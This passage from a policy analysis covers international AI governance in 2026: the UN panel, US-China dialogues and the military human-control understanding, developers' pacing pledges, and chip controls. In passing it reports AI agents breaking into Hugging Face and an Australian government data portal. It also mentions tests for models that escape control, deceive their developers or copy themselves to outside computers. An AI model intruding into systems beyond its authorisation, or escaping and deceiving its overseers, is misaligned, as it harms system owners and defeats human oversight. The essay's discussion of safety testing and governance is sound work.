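The UN has concentrated on sharing information. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report, without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue is a forum where governments, companies and others can compare their policies, with its first two meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a government, and both are limited to non-military AI, so they cannot deal directly with the weapons that make people fear a monopoly.

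The United States objected even to this panel. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and most American allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Kratsios had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

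Fear of losing a race doesn't explain that vote well, because a panel that summarises research cannot slow anyone down. The Trump administration has also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, where no comparable advantage was at stake. Its distrust of international organisations is probably part of the explanation, and that distrust would still hinder cooperation even if American officials stopped believing in decisive advantage.

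The General Assembly took up AI again in the week of 21 September 2026, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises the main events. The scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On the same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech to world leaders, and Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wanted stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

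At the Security Council the next day, according to Yeni Şafak, Amodei asked for global standards for testing whether models could escape control or be misused. A briefing creates no obligations for countries. The council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He welcomed the speeches but said countries needed enforceable rules. He wanted governments to license AI systems before companies built or released them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and ban the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. Companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market.

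His institute also helped organise a forum in New York that month at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They wanted talks to begin in November at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

### Two accounts of one dialogue

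The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue with another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

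The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government called it the China-US AI Dialogue. Trump said Xi had seemed to like the new name, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports only that China's foreign ministry "respects the US side's wording". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability.

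The more important disagreement is about where governments should write the rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman, asked whether dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, said the UN should be the main channel. China can expect many friendly votes there, while in bilateral talks the United States can make more use of its lead in chips.

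Neither side defined an "incident" in its summary. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. The question was urgent because OpenAI's agents had already got into an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, wrote that if agents reached sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

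Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement included no commitment to slow AI development. If American officials showed Chinese officials a test for whether a model is deceiving its developers, both countries would be safer and neither would lose much. A test of how well a model designs weapons is harder to share, because its questions may reveal what the test's builders know.

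Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should be involved in every major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's more general remark that the countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no military limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

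The agreement would cover more than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how compliance would be checked, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A satellite cannot show who made a decision inside a command post. In an interview with VOA, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council feared that commanders under pressure would simply follow the machine's advice, which would leave humans involved in every decision without really making it.

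The November round of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. According to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two governments had confirmed the round for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place. The link to trade gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but it also means that other disputes could disrupt it. An emergency channel should keep working during a tariff dispute, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

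### Competition while they talk

In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI needed careful watching but that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly warned such rules could hold America back in its race with China. Bessent said that the military agreement would not affect the competition for supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

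The belief that the United States is ahead in AI may also have made the talks easier. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Trump's confidence in the US lead gave him more freedom to approve them. If Chan is right, a breakthrough in China could make Washington less willing to talk when talks would matter most. Chan also considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

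The United States has meanwhile been organising cooperation without China. On 15 November it and nine other members of Pax Silica, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that they promised to protect AI supply chains and keep sensitive technology away from "hostile actors". They also proposed working groups on AI adoption and security. China's foreign ministry replied that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings".

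This kind of cooperation makes an American lead less threatening to countries inside the group. But China would be excluded from the benefits the winner shares with its allies, which in the RAND game lowers China's payoff for coming second and gives it more reason to accelerate.

At about the same time, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress (IFP) had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from such data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the United States cut off both sources, China would lose about 40 per cent of its advanced compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effective compute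 grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the loss would set China's developers back by a little over two months, although they would also have fewer chips for running finished models.

China said the rules broke the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals that the United States needs, which kept the truce going while China waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rules.

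### The companies' promise to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slowing the improvement of the best AI models. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. Martin thinks the industry prefers "pacing" to a pause because its leaders believe somebody will eventually build self-improving AI anyway, and they hope to slow progress just enough to get safeguards ready.

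Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to let in such evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman said that OpenAI would match the promise. This pledge is the easiest to check, because outsiders can find out whether the evaluators have been hired, what they may see and whether they can publish it. If the evaluators reported on each company's largest training runs, they could also supply some of the monitoring that a common limit would need.

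A promise about speed, such as Amodei's at the Security Council, is much vaguer. Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI, but each company would judge for itself how much to slow down. A better pledge would name an observable trigger. For example, a company could promise not to train a larger model for three months if evaluators found that its current one could copy itself to outside computers. Employees of AI companies also backed slowing down in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter does not bind their employers, though employees can embarrass a company or resign from it.

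Martin says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also break American antitrust law, so they might need the government's permission as well as each other's trust.

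All four companies are American. If they halved their speed for six months while Chinese developers seven months behind continued as before, the Americans would make three months' progress and the Chinese six, shrinking the gap to four months. It might shrink by less, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. The companies could therefore keep their lead through a limited slowdown, but an American president who considers that lead decisive may still see every lost month as a danger.

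### Access without limits

The agreements and pledges differ greatly in how far they bind anyone:

| Arrangement | Force | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Cannot bind governments | None |
| Declaration by 22 countries | Political statement | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement | None |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Spoken, known mainly from Bessent | Concerns use only |
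| Developers' pledges | Voluntary | Slower progress if a company thinks it necessary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty among its members | Training and joint projects |
| EU AI Act | Binding law for companies that sell in the EU | Testing, security and incident reports |
| US chip controls | Binding American law | Less compute for China |

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not limit how capable the models can be. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI excludes national defence and lets governments exempt their national security work.

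Governments that speak against an AI monopoly have mostly asked for access. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, without a vote and with American support. Guterres later asked for a $3 billion fund for the same purpose, which is less than half a per cent of what the four largest American cloud and platform companies were planning to invest in a single year. The fund could pay for training and some shared computing, but it would not make being second nearly as good as being first. China has not backed its language with limits on itself, and Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen contains no offer to cap Chinese models.

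No binding measure restricts a country's AI development more than the chip controls that the United States, the leader in AI, has imposed on China, its closest follower. The controls may give American developers more time, which they could choose to spend on safety. But the controls also strengthen the advantage that China complains about, so China has no reason to treat them as the start of a shared limit.

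Widening access to AI can make it harder to limit. A government that helps twenty countries build frontier models will make a monopoly much less likely, but it will then need all twenty to sign any agreement to stop building them. Publishing a model's weights also widens access, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Sharing less capable models, or chips in data centres that inspectors can visit, would reduce this problem.

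Countries that cannot win the AI race could still impose some limits without the leaders' consent. The European Union, India and Japan are valuable markets, and they could refuse to buy from any developer that kept inspectors out of its largest training runs. A company that expected to dominate the world might accept the lost sales, but they would be much harder to ignore for one that needed the income to build its next data centre. Its government might threaten tariffs in response.
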